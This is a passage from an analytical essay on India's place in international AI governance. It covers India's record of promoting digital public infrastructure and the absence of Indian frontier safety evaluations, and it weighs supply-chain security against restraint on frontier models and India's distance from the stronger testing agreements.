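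India has persuaded other developing countries on related subjects. As president of the G20 in 2023, it got the group to endorse "digital public infrastructure", India's term for shared national systems of identity, payments and data. UN members used the term in their Global Digital Compact in 2024. Ethiopia, Morocco and the Philippines have built identity systems with MOSIP, open-source software from Bengaluru. India also campaigned successfully for the African Union to become a full member of the G20, which gave dozens of countries representation they had lacked.

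In those cases India had something that worked, and it either gave it away or spent political effort on someone else's membership. It has no equivalent in frontier safety yet. Its safety institute has no frontier evaluations to share, the spare GPUs are for sale at commercial rates, and the New Delhi charter on access provided no chips. The identity software suggests that other governments would take Indian testing tools seriously if they were free and useful. It does not show that they would accept limits on AI on India's recommendation, because a payment system benefits the country that adopts it, while a testing treaty mostly requires trust.

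### Guarding the supply and limiting the frontier

Supply-chain security and restraint partly overlap. Withholding a dangerous model fails if someone steals it, so any serious limit has to include protection against theft. An agreement on training runs would also require information about where large clusters are and who is renting them. The November chip rule requires data centres to check their customers, which could begin to provide that information, and India's suppliers will gain practice in making these checks.

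The same measures can also serve a race to build stronger models. Ten countries could guard their chips perfectly, share them among themselves and develop models as fast as possible, with nobody testing the results. The three texts that India signed contain no request for an American company to slow down, publish an evaluation or admit an inspector. Their checks are aimed at customers and thieves. A restraint agreement would also have to cover the leading developers, and India's membership does not show whether it would support that.

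Alignment with the United States also does not explain why India has kept away from the more demanding safety texts. Finland and Norway, which launched the call for mandatory testing, were in Pax Silica by June. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates backed the call and also signed in San Francisco. Britain and Japan signed there six days after joining the Paris Declaration on evaluating frontier models. At least half of the ten San Francisco signatories have therefore endorsed stronger safety measures than the United States has. India could do the same without leaving any group it belongs to. The proposed working group on security and resilience would be a natural place to raise testing with the United States, the only government that can require it of most frontier companies.
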